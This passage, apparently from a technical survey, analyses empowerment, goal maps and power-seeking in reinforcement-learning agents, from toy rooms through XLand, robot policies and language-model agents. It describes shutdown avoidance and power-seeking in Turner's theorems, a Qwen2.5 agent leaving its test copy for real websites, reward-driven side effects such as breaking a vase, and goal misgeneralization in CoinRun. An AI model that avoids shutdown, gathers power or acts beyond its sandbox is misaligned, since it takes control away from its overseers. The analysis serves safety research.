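| Lamps named per instruction | Instructions | Instructions each pattern satisfies | Bits certified by perfect success | Fewest patterns needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
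| 2 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 80 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 5 | 32 |

The six patterns in the second row are the one with all lamps off and the five with three neighbouring lamps lit, counting lamps 5 and 1 as neighbours. Any instruction about two lamps, such as "lamp 1 on and lamp 4 off", fits at least one of these patterns. An agent in a room that allowed only these six would have 2.58 bits of empowerment and succeed on all forty of these instructions.

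Training on instructions about one lamp therefore rewards control of each lamp separately, but not necessarily joint control of all five. A user might still get joint control by giving five instructions in turn, but only if the agent leaves the earlier lamps alone while it obeys the later instructions, which a reward for one lamp at a time doesn't require. A time discount would help in this room because flipping one switch is quicker than flipping five, but the all-on policy would earn more reward if a master switch were nearer than the lamp's own switch.

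The certified amount falls quickly as the success rate drops. At a success rate of 90%, the ten instructions certify 0.53 bits, and at 50% they certify nothing, because an agent that ignores its instructions does equally well. The 32 full instructions still certify 1.52 bits at a success rate of 50%, because an agent is unlikely to satisfy one by accident. An agent that always does the opposite of its instruction has a success rate of zero, but the ten instructions still certify 1 bit for it. It has control but uses it wrongly, like the agent that walks to the mirror image of its goal.

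### Goals built from predicates

XLand, a simulated 3D world in which players move, carry objects and compete, has a much larger set of goals similar to the lamp instructions. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents there on goals assembled from about 200 predicates. Each predicate states that one thing is or is not near, on, seeing or holding another. A goal joins predicates with "and" into options, and joins the options with "or". For example, an agent might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent who is not holding the yellow one. Over 900 time steps, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in which its goal is true.

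Stooke and colleagues define a function φ from the state to the truth values of all the predicates, which is a goal map in the sense used here. A goal labels which combinations of truth values earn reward. There are more than 10¹⁸ goals with three options of three predicates each, so the entropy of a goal drawn evenly from them is almost 60 bits. Achieving a goal takes far less control than that. If the predicates are independent and each is true half the time, an option with three predicates holds by chance one time in eight, so perfect success is worth 3 bits. With three such options joined by "or", the goal holds by chance 33% of the time and perfect success is worth only 1.6 bits. Adding predicates with "and" therefore increases the control needed, while adding options with "or" reduces it. Real XLand goals need more control than these figures suggest, because an agent rarely ends up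 holding a purple sphere by accident.

Two features of the training further increased the need for control. Stooke and colleagues discarded training tasks on which a player acting at random already scored well, which removed goals that come true by accident. In the first two of five rounds of training, they also used self reward-play, which rewards the agent for making its goal true, then for making it false again, and so on without a reset. To do well, the agent has to control the goal's truth value in both directions. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that can't observe its reward risks losing it by touching anything, which discourages it from interacting with the world. Agents trained without self reward-play earned any reward at all on significantly fewer tasks.

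Stooke and colleagues tested the agents on 11,746 tasks excluded from training. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of them, and on every task that people could solve. Its median score was 112% of the reference value, and its 10th-percentile score was 82%. The reference value comes from the best mixture of trained agents and is not a theoretical maximum. The agent also did well on hand-written tasks such as Capture the Flag, which it had not trained on. This is strong evidence that an agent can follow new combinations of familiar predicates. The tests could not show how it would handle a predicate outside the 200, because the goal language could not express one.

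### Sentences that the agent invents

XLand's designers coded the meaning of every predicate. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent called IMAGINE that has to learn what sentences mean. It moves a hand around a flat world with three objects. It can grasp the objects and can grow living ones by bringing them supplies. A simple grammar produces 256 achievable goals, such as "go bottom left", "grasp red cat" and "grow green animal". After each attempt, a program acting as a caregiver describes what the agent achieved. The agent trains a network to predict whether a scene matches a sentence, and uses the prediction as its reward.

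The sentences overlap, so one outcome can satisfy several of them. An agent holding a red cat has satisfied "grasp red cat", "grasp any cat", "grasp red animal", "grasp any animal" and "grasp any red thing". The grammar has dozens of sentences about grasping, but if the agent ends each attempt holding one of the three objects in front of it, its choice carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The range of grasping goals comes from the variety of scenes, which draw on 32 types of object.

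Colas and colleagues held back from training some sentences that combined familiar words in new ways. The agent succeeded 95% of the time on training sentences in new scenes, but only 51% of the time on the held-back sentences. That rose to 76% when it also practised on goals it made up by swapping words that had appeared in the same position. For example, after hearing "grasp red lion", "grow red lion" and "grasp green tree", it could set itself the goal "grow green tree".

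The caregiver never mentioned growing plants. Before practising this goal, agents asked to grow a plant brought food and water equally often, as they would for an animal, although plants in this world grow only with water. The network that judged success had seen no examples of growing plants, but it rewarded only the attempts with water, and the agents then shifted towards bringing water. The states that counted as success therefore depended on the network's judgments, which here happened to match the intended meaning. If the network had judged wrongly, the same sentence would have specified a different goal.

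Only 45% of the imagined goals were achievable. "Grow red lamp" is grammatical but impossible, so it adds no control, like the goals behind the locked door. When Colas and colleagues raised the share of impossible goals, the gain on held-back sentences was no longer significant, although the agent still explored more. The design of the policy network mattered even more than the imagined goals. The results above come from a network that processes each object separately with shared weights. A network that took in the whole scene at once succeeded on about 15% of the held-back sentences, with or without imagined goals. An agent that can name a feature in a goal therefore doesn't necessarily learn to control that feature under a new description.

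### Following an instruction or recognising the scene

More recent systems accept ordinary language instead of a small grammar. *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an agent built on the Gemini language model that plays a range of 3D games. It takes instructions in words and images, reasons about high-level goals and talks with the user. The report claims that the agent greatly narrows the gap to human performance and generalises robustly to unseen environments. However, following familiar requests in a new environment is a different test from following new requests, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other.

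Robotics research has tested instructions more directly. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a sentence and output motor commands. They grew out of imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded demonstrations. The argument linking a goal-reaching reward to mutual information therefore doesn't apply to that training. The satisfaction floor still applies to the results, because it depends only on how often each trajectory satisfies each instruction.

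A success rate can be misleading about whether an agent follows instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that received instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time on 24 simulated manipulation tasks, and the same kind of model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time. The training and test scenes were so similar that a model could mostly infer the task from the image alone.

The satisfaction floor gives the wrong answer here if it is computed by pooling attempts from different starting states. Suppose the 24 tasks are equally common and success at one never counts as success at another. Pooling all the attempts gives P = 0.446 and K/N = 0.446/24, and the formula returns about 1.6 bits for a robot that never received an instruction. This is a mistake because the theorem holds the starting state s fixed. If each scene comes with only one instruction, N is 1 within every scene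 and the certified control is zero. A fair test gives the robot several instructions in the same scene, for example "pick up the cup" and "pick up the spoon" with both on the table.

The LangForce comparison shows that the tasks scarcely required instructions, so the success rate can't establish whether the model trained with instructions ignores them. Other work suggests that such models use instructions poorly. *APT* (2026) summarises several benchmark studies as finding that most of them treat an instruction as a label for a known task rather than a description, and that high success on familiar instructions collapses with new objects, skills or combinations. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise notes that high task success can coexist with memorisation and weak use of the instruction.

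Mutual information can be the same whether a robot understands its instructions or has memorised them as codes. In either case, a robot that carries out a different task for each of 24 sentences in the same scene has log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits of control over those tasks. The difference appears only with a new sentence, which matches none of the memorised codes. According to *APT*, the LangForce method trains a model to raise the mutual information between its actions and the instruction, given what it sees. That objective favours a robot that uses its instructions, but *APT* notes that the work focused more on familiar tasks than on new ones.

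Many of these robot policies start from a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, in the hope that its grasp of language will carry over. To test how much of it does, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, built 50 simulated tasks that vary the wording of instructions, the visual scene and the objects. They found that further training on robot actions can erode the original model's general reasoning. A robot may therefore understand fewer requests as it learns to move.

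### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text, such as a web page or the output of a program, and responds with text that triggers actions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, proposed a way to estimate how much influence such an agent has without scoring any goals. Their method, EELMA, estimates

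average over visited states s of I(A ; S₊ | s)

where A is the agent's next action and S₊ is again a random later state. This is effective empowerment with single actions in place of skills.

EELMA turns each observation and action into a list of numbers with a language encoder, then trains two scoring functions on recorded attempts. One scores how well a later observation matches the current observation and action, and the other does the same without the action. The average difference between the scores estimates how much information the action adds about the later observation. Each function's training objective is a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two such estimates could be too high or too low.

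Song and colleagues tested EELMA in text versions of two small puzzles, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could calculate the true empowerment. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When the same state was worded in many ways, a method that simply counted outcomes was typically off by 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 on the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA was off by 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

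The estimated influence per action is small and depends on how the agent works. When the agent was not prompted to reason before acting, the estimate fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the estimates rose with average reward in three of the four domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 across four models. There was no relationship in the shopping domain, where Song and colleagues suggest the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices, not in getting around the site. Pooled over the whole benchmark, the correlation was 0.39, still higher than for simple measures of how varied the agent's behaviour was.

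The exceptions show that an estimate over the whole observation also counts influence unrelated to the task. Qwen2.5 did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment, because 40% of its attempts left the test copy and went to real external websites. It influenced which pages appeared, but nothing the tasks asked for. On the retail tasks of a customer-service benchmark, where models passed only 3–7% of the time, smaller models invented a variety of invalid commands and got a variety of error messages back, which the estimate counted as control. On the same benchmark's airline tasks, the estimate rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, in the same order as reward. With only three models, however, the orders would match by chance one time in six.

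In another experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could reach a shop's administration panel. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The negative figure reflects estimation error, but the difference was statistically significant. The method identified the valid login as a moment when the agent gained influence, even though logging in earned no reward by itself.

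EELMA's estimates depend on the goals agents were given, even though its formula doesn't include them. If an agent always took the same action in the same state, the mutual information would be zero, however many things the agent could have done. Song and colleagues gave agents many different tasks partly to avoid this, and for WebArena they had a language model write extra ones. The estimates therefore reflect the control agents exercised while working on a particular set of requests, measured over everything on the page. A goal-space version would replace the later observation with the list of requests it satisfies, so Qwen's visits to outside websites would count only if a request concerned them.

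### Instruction-tuned language models

Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples or ratings of good responses to requests, which are goals stated in sentences. There seems to be no published test of whether this training raises the model's empowerment over whatever people ask for. Song and colleagues compare models of different sizes and from different developers, all from 2024 and 2025, so their comparisons can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from differences in size and training data. A test would compare one model before and after tuning, with the same tools and environment.

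The theory doesn't settle the question either. Ratings of a response may depend on tone, length and style, so the reward can depend on more than whether the final state satisfies the request. A chatbot without tools also mostly affects the text it writes. It could simply repeat its instruction, which would give high mutual information between the instruction and the text but no useful control.

The satisfaction floor would suit an experiment with agents that use tools. Researchers could start an agent many times from the same state, give it one of 1,000 requests each time, and have a checker judge each final state against its own request and a sample of the others. If the agent succeeded 40% of the time and the average final state satisfied three of the 1,000 requests, the floor would be 2.4 bits. Running the experiment before and after tuning the model would give comparable figures, and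 repeating it with requests unlike those used in tuning would test whether any gain extends to new sentences. The result would also depend on how many features each request combined, since a model could satisfy a thousand one-feature requests and still fail when a request combines two of those features.

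## What happens to the parts of the world that no goal mentions?

Training rewards an agent for controlling a feature that no goal mentions if doing so helps it reach the goals it does receive. For example, a robot arm trained on goals about a box's position learned to reach round the box and push it. Otherwise, the reward doesn't depend directly on what happens to the feature, so the agent may leave it alone or ruin it. When ruining it saves time, the reward favours doing so.

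### A key that no goal names

In a variant of the room with the box and the lamps, two of the box's four shelves are behind a locked door, and the key hangs on a hook. Each goal still names only a shelf, and the four shelves are equally likely. If someone has taken the key away, the robot can put the box only on the two shelves outside the door, so it can meet half of its goals and has 1 bit of control over the box. With the key, it can meet all of them and has 2 bits. No goal mentions the key, but a robot that has learned to fetch it earns more reward than one that hasn't.

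Suppose that carrying the box to any shelf takes 10 steps, fetching the key adds 6, and an attempt lasts 50 steps. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until the box is in place. The total rewards are as follows.

| What the robot does | Goal is a near shelf | Goal is a far shelf | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fetches the key | −10 | −50 | −30 |
| Always fetches the key | −16 | −16 | −16 |
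| Fetches it only for far shelves | −10 | −16 | −13 |

The best policy fetches the key only when the goal needs it. An observer who sees whether the robot took the key therefore learns which side of the door the shelf is on, which is 1 bit about the goal. The box's final position already gives 2 bits about the goal, including the side, so the key adds no information.

The result changes if the robot has to decide about the key before it hears its goal. Suppose it passes the hook early on, and coming back later would take 20 steps. Taking the key adds 6 steps to every attempt. Leaving it adds 20 steps to half of them, or 10 on average, so the best policy now always takes the key. In general, an agent should collect an item in advance if doing so adds fewer steps than getting it later would, multiplied by the probability of needing it. An agent that waits for instructions may therefore have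 a reason to collect items it might not need, unlike one that hears its goal at the start.

If the goals cover only the two near shelves, the probability of needing the key is zero. The robot has 1 bit of control over the box with or without the key, and fetching it wastes 6 steps. Changing only the goal space therefore changes the robot's habits. In the grid world of Ji and colleagues, by contrast, an agent that followed potential empowerment fetched a key without having any task.

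The agent may also lose or damage useful objects when its current goal doesn't require them. Suppose the robot has a near-shelf goal and knocks the key down a drain on the way. The loss cuts goal-space empowerment from 2 bits to 1, but it doesn't affect this attempt, and the room resets before the next one, so training doesn't teach the robot to protect the key.

### Power as average value over many rewards

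Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a definition of power that suits this question. They take up a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they let each goal be a reward function R. The power of a state s is

power(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · average over R of [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*_R(s) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can get from s when the reward is R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite when the agent looks far ahead.

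Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead end has power ½, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power ⅔, the average of the larger of two draws. If the agent can settle in any of n places and is patient enough to ignore travel time, power is n/(n+1).

Power depends on the distribution of rewards as well as on the state. Turner and colleagues note that if the distribution rewards only being in a dead end, the dead end has the most power.

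They compare the measure with empowerment over a fixed number of steps and find two faults in fixed-step empowerment. In one small world, its value depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd. In another pair of worlds, it gives two states the same score although only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a final state independently. They add that empowerment over whole trajectories might fix the second fault. Effective and potential empowerment, as used here, avoid the first by measuring the state at a random later moment.

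Now let every reward depend on the state only through the goal map, so that R(s) = r(φ(s)). Writing out the discounted sum, the weight on the state t steps ahead is (1−γ)γᵗ⁻¹, which is the probability that a random later moment S₊ falls at step t. The definition becomes

power_φ(s) = average over r of [ max over π of Σ_x p(φ(S₊) = x | s, π) · r(x) ]

where x runs over the goal values. The state matters only through the probabilities of goal values that the agent can bring about from it. If two states offer the same choice of probabilities, they have equal power, however much they differ in other ways.

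The table gives the power of a patient robot in three versions of the locked-door room, again with independent rewards between 0 and 1. In the last row, rewards can depend on the robot's cell, the box's shelf and the lamps, which together have 1,152 arrangements.

| Rewards depend on | Everything works | The key is lost | All five lamps are broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box's shelf | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
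| The lamp pattern | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| The whole arrangement | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.973 |

When rewards depend only on the box, breaking every lamp does not change the agent's power. When they depend on the whole arrangement, breaking the lamps lowers power by only 0.026, although it removes 5 bits of empowerment. The drop is small because the best of 36 random numbers is nearly as good as the best of 1,152. Power over a very large set of outcomes is therefore a poor measure of how many of them the agent has lost.

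Turner and colleagues use the example of an agent crossing a room that contains a vase. Their results suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves the agent with fewer options. This holds when rewards can differ between a room with a whole vase and a room with a broken one. If every reward depends only on some other object, such as a box, the options lost by breaking the vase make no difference to any reward, and the argument gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid breaking it.

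### What the theorems count

The theorems about power compare reward functions with their rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. For example, a version of the game Pac-Man might have three possible endings, in which a ghost kills the player at once or the player survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Dying has the highest reward in two of them, and surviving is best in the other four.

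Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for finite worlds that the agent observes completely. One covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a rearranged copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward make the larger set optimal as make the smaller one optimal. Shutdown is usually modeled as a single state that the agent can't leave, so for most rearrangements these agents do better by avoiding it.

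Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace the assumption that the agent is optimal with the requirement that its decisions be retargetable. Let θ be whatever setting steers the decision, such as a reward function, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The decision rule is retargetable from A to B with multiplicity n if every θ that leads it to favour A has n rearrangements that lead it to favour B. These rearrangements must all be different and allowed by the problem. Then, among the rearrangements of any θ, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

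Many decision rules meet this condition. An agent that always picks the ending with the lowest reward still avoids the ghost under four of the six reward functions, and so does one that picks endings at random but favours high rewards. A rule that picks the ghost regardless of the rewards does not meet the condition.

They then consider rewards built from a few chosen features. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The reward at the end of an attempt is a weighted count of the items the player holds, so the goal map keeps only four numbers from the whole screen. Suppose a learning algorithm can explore three rooms beyond the first, and the four weights are positive and all different. If the trained player stays in the first room, where it can get only a key, the key must be worth more than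 the sword outside. Swapping those two weights makes the sword worth more, and training then produces a player that leaves. It leaves to get a more valuable item, although no weight rewards leaving the room itself.

Turner and Tadepalli present this part as a semi-formal argument, and it proves less than the word "most" suggests. A single swap gives n = 1, which means at least as many settings favour leaving as favour staying. Four different weights can be assigned to four items in 24 ways, and the key beats the sword in exactly 12 of them. This even split applies to a player that has time for only one item. In their list of possible inventories, a player that leaves can also finish with both a sword and a key, which always beats a key alone when both weights are positive. A player able to reach every inventory on the list would therefore leave under all 24 assignments.

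The strength of the theorem's guarantee in favour of leaving the first room therefore depends on which features earn reward. When Turner and Tadepalli let every possible screen have its own reward, n is roughly the number of screens outside the room divided by the number inside, which is very large. With item weights, the guarantee for the same game and room is much weaker.

Goals about the box need the same care. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the box is on shelf 1, which is true in 288 of the 1,152 arrangements. Rearranging full states can move this reward to any set of 288 arrangements, but only four of those sets are goals about the box alone. A result that holds for most of the sets may fail for all four. The theorem requires each rearranged setting to be allowed, which rules out the other sets, so its rearrangements have to swap shelves, not full states.

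Swapping near shelves with far ones shows that at least half of the box goals need the key. With two near shelves and six far ones, the far set contains three copies of the near set, so n is 3 and at least three quarters of the goals need the key. If all the shelves are near, there is nothing to swap. The theorem then reproduces the locked-door calculation, and it gives no reason to keep the lamps working, because a working lamp adds no goal value.

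### From the theorems to trained agents

The theorems are about most reward functions, but a designer picks one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so the rewards used in practice may not be typical. They reply that rewards without bad incentives may still be hard to find. The objection is weaker in goal-conditioned training, because the designer writes down the goal distribution. We can then calculate how often the key helps, as in the table of step counts, without relying on a claim about most rewards.

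Power can also differ from what a given goal requires. Turner and colleagues construct a world in which one action leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with a power of ⅔. The first action is optimal with probability only ⅓, because power averages the value attainable under each reward function, while the probability of optimality depends only on how often an action is best. Similarly, taking the key would leave the robot better placed for a random goal, but the robot leaves it on its hook when it knows that its goal is a near shelf.

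An agent gathers means only if it can learn to. DQN, an algorithm from 2015 that learned to play many Atari games, never gets out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whichever items earn the reward. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that DQN is not retargetable away from that room, and they expect algorithms that explore better to be more retargetable. If they are right, agents would gather means more often as training methods improve, even if the rewards stayed the same.

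The largest gap lies between the reward and what the trained network pursues. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will maximise reward in situations unlike its training. They explicitly speculate that very capable agents may come to pursue goals of their own, that different rewards would instil different goals, and that the theorems would then apply to these agents. The argument about real agents depends on this speculation, since the theorems require behaviour to change when the reward changes and don't establish what a network has learned.

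A goal-conditioned policy allows a partial test, because its goal input steers its decisions. Researchers could keep the network fixed, give it each shelf in turn as its goal, and record whether it fetches the key. If it succeeds at the far shelves and takes the key only for those goals, it gathers means as the theory of optimal policies predicts. If it also takes the key for near shelves, it has learned a habit that the reward doesn't require. The test covers only the goals and rooms the researchers try.

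### Agents that seek well-placed states

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that gather means without a goal. Their method rewards potential empowerment directly, unlike goal-reaching training. It trains two policies. The first learns skills that a decoder can identify from their outcomes. The average value of eight random skills from a state estimates how much control that state offers. The second policy receives this estimate as its reward, so it learns to go where many skills are available. In each attempt, the second policy acts for 100 steps, then a randomly chosen skill takes over for 300 steps, or up to 900 in the survival game.

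The experiments are relevant to the choice of goal features because the decoder can receive fewer features than the policies do. The decoder acts as the goal map, so control counts only if it shows up in the features the decoder receives.

| World | Features the decoder sees | What the empowerment-seeking policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged ant in an arena with a ball | All 42 numbers in the state | Walks to the middle of the arena |
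| The same arena | The ball's x and y | Walks to the ball |
| Gripper and three blocks in a corner | The blocks' positions (9 numbers) | Moves in behind the blocks and stays there |
| Crafter, a survival game | The 12 numbers in the player's inventory | Gathers materials, makes tools and stays alive |

In the second row, the ant is not rewarded for its position, but it walks to the ball because it must be close to the ball to move it. Likewise, the gripper goes to the blocks although none of the gripper's features are rewarded. Once a skill takes over, the ant kicks the ball in different directions and the gripper knocks the blocks around.

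The ants' destinations in the two worlds can't show by themselves that the choice of goal features mattered. When goals mention only the ball, the ball starts in the centre of the arena, so an ant that walks to the ball also walks to the centre. When goals mention everything, the ball lies 1.5 metres past the centre, close to where the ant ends up. The skills are better evidence, since they spread the ant over the arena in one world and send the ball in different directions in the other. Placing the ball in a random corner would separate walking to the ball from walking to the centre.

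In Crafter, the player gathers wood and stone, builds tools and fights off enemies. The agents were never rewarded for the game's 22 achievements, but they reached seven or eight per attempt. With the same amount of training, the best earlier method that explores without a task reward reached about 5.5. Ji and colleagues left health, hunger and thirst out of the decoder's input, because control over them would include skills that lower the player's own health. The agents learned to dodge and kill zombies anyway. A dead player can't change its inventory, so staying alive is a means to other goals, like the key. A separate agent rewarded only for surviving did not learn the more complex crafting.

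The agents also built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. The reward may favour building directly, rather than only as a means of survival, because placing an item takes it out of the inventory and so changes the numbers the decoder receives. The evidence is pictures of selected attempts, one from each of five training runs, which don't show how often agents build shelters or how much longer they live as a result.

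When all 42 features counted, the method worked only with random noise added to the states that the decoder sees. The noise stops the method from rewarding tiny differences, but the version that judged skills strictly from their own starting state still rewarded them. Its estimated control was high even though the ant hardly moved, much like the robots that learned to pose. Two earlier methods for seeking empowerment also barely moved the ant in this world.

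These agents receive their skill only after 100 steps, so, like the robot that has to decide about the key before it hears its goal, they must prepare in advance. They are also rewarded at every step for being well placed. The experiments show that such agents can learn to collect the means that the chosen features require, but not that ordinary goal-reaching training leads agents to collect more than their current goal requires.

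### Side effects and the goals that penalise them

A side effect is a change to the world that the reward neither requires nor penalises. Suppose a robot's shortest path to a nearby shelf takes 10 steps and knocks over a vase, while a path around the vase takes 12. With a reward of −1 per step, the robot gets −10 if it breaks the vase and −12 if it goes around. Training therefore favours breaking the vase, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether the vase is broken.

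One remedy is to penalise an agent for losing the ability to do other things. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed such a method in 2020, called attainable utility preservation. The designer adds a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent never has to pursue. For each one, the method estimates Qᵢ(s,a), how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and compares it with the value after doing nothing. In simplified form, the new reward is

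R(s,a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

where n is the number of auxiliary goals and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

What the penalty protects depends on the auxiliary goals. The next table shows the penalty for each accident in the locked-door room, with a vase added and λ = 1. Here Qᵢ is 1 if the robot could still achieve goal i and 0 if it couldn't. The lamp goals are the ten instructions "lamp 1 on", "lamp 1 off" and so on, and a broken lamp stays off.

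| Auxiliary goals | Break lamp 1 | Drop the key down the drain | Break the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four shelves | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The ten lamp instructions | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| "The vase is whole" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All fifteen | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

With shelves as the auxiliary goals, the robot protects the key but isn't penalized for breaking anything else. Adding more goals protects more features but reduces the penalty for damaging each one. The detour around the vase adds two steps, so the robot takes it only if the penalty for breaking the vase is more than 2. That requires λ above 2 when the vase is the only auxiliary goal and above 30 when there are fifteen.

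Because the formula takes an absolute value, the penalty counts gains as well as losses. Picking up the key makes the far shelves quicker to reach, so a version of the penalty that takes time into account also penalizes picking it up. This restrains an agent from gathering power, but it discourages useful means along with harmful ones.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli reported that in small grid worlds, randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to make agents careful, even though such rewards carry no information about what the designer wants. A calculation suggests why this works and where it may fail. If a random reward covers full states, and breaking the vase puts half of all arrangements out of reach, the best arrangement is in the lost half with probability ½. With ten independent random rewards, the chance that none has its best arrangement in the lost half is about one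 in a thousand. But in a large room the loss is tiny. The room has 2,304 arrangements, counting the vase's state, and breaking the vase lowers the best reward a patient robot can attain by only about 0.0004 on average. Random rewards that depend only on the box would not reflect the damage at all.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues took a related approach in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Their agent earns an extra reward for still being able to complete possible future tasks, each defined by a goal state to reach. A broken vase rules out half of these states if they are full arrangements of the room, but none if they are shelves, so here too the goal map determines what the agent has reason to protect.

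Krakovna and colleagues also identify an unwanted incentive. An agent with an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible has a reason to stop a visitor from throwing out the vase. To remove this incentive, they compare the agent with a default course of action, such as doing nothing, and exclude from the reward every task that would have become impossible under that default. In their grid-world tests, this avoided the interference and prevented side effects better than the common method of penalising irreversible actions. Both approaches still measure what the agent could do, which may differ from what the people in the room could do.

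### Features that always accompanied the goal

The designer fixes and knows the goal map, but the agent has only its rewards to go on, and different goal maps can produce identical rewards throughout training. Suppose that during training a lamp always shone above the shelf that the goal named. "Put the box on the named shelf" and "put the box under the light" then earn the same reward on every attempt, and the box's final place carries the same 2 bits about the goal in both cases. However long training continues in that room, it can't distinguish a policy that follows the light from one that follows the instruction.

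Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end. The agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but they used these skills to reach the place where the coin had been during training.

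In another of their experiments, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training, chests outnumbered keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. In testing, keys outnumbered chests, and the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. A policy that took only as many keys as it needed would have done just as well in training. The robot in the locked-door room could go wrong in the same way if every training goal involved a shelf beyond the door. Always fetching the key and fetching it only when the goal requires it would then produce the same behavior in training, and only goals on the near side of the door could reveal the difference.

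## What if the agent is rewarded for a person's control?

An assistant can help someone without knowing what they want. For example, it can clear a hallway or steady a vehicle, which makes it easier for the person to do whatever they had in mind. Some researchers apply this idea by giving the assistant a reward that rises with the person's empowerment. The choice of features matters here too, because the assistant will give the person control over the features included in the empowerment measure.

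### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer the goal wrongly settles on door B. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C. The reward is

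R = R_other + c · E(s)

where E(s) is the person's estimated empowerment, c is its weight, and R_other covers anything else the designer wants, such as avoiding collisions.

Du and colleagues tested this on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see where the person wants to go. The table gives the share of 100 attempts in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in the successful attempts.

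| How the assistant decides | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every cell of the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

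Goal inference worked best when the list of possible goals was short and included the true one. It failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither made any progress. The assistant that raised empowerment never got stuck like this, but people starting in the centre took almost twice as long to reach the goal.

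Du and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A trained copilot could alter the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. Computing empowerment was too slow for live play, so they used a rough substitute, the variance of the craft's final positions over ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that was also rewarded for this variance. Players found the task easier with the second copilot. They also reported feeling more in control, but that increase was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

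The weight c had to be small, because when it was too large the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft on the ground can no longer move, so a measure based on how widely its position can vary is higher in the air. Counting only where the craft comes to rest would remove the incentive to hover, but the designer would have to know that the player wants to land.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, reward the agent for the person's effective empowerment, which measures what the person's actual behaviour achieves. They compute it for each action and sum it over the attempt with a discount. They argue that this reward helps people reach the states they want, because it covers only behaviour people already show. A learned representation lets them estimate it with little compute. Their method beat earlier ones on harder versions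 of the blocked grid and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

They also prove that, over long horizons, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the reward the person earns on average. The proof assumes that the person is roughly rational, every state is reachable, and the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption fails for anyone who cares about only a few features, for the same reason that Ji and colleagues' guarantee fails for goals about the box.

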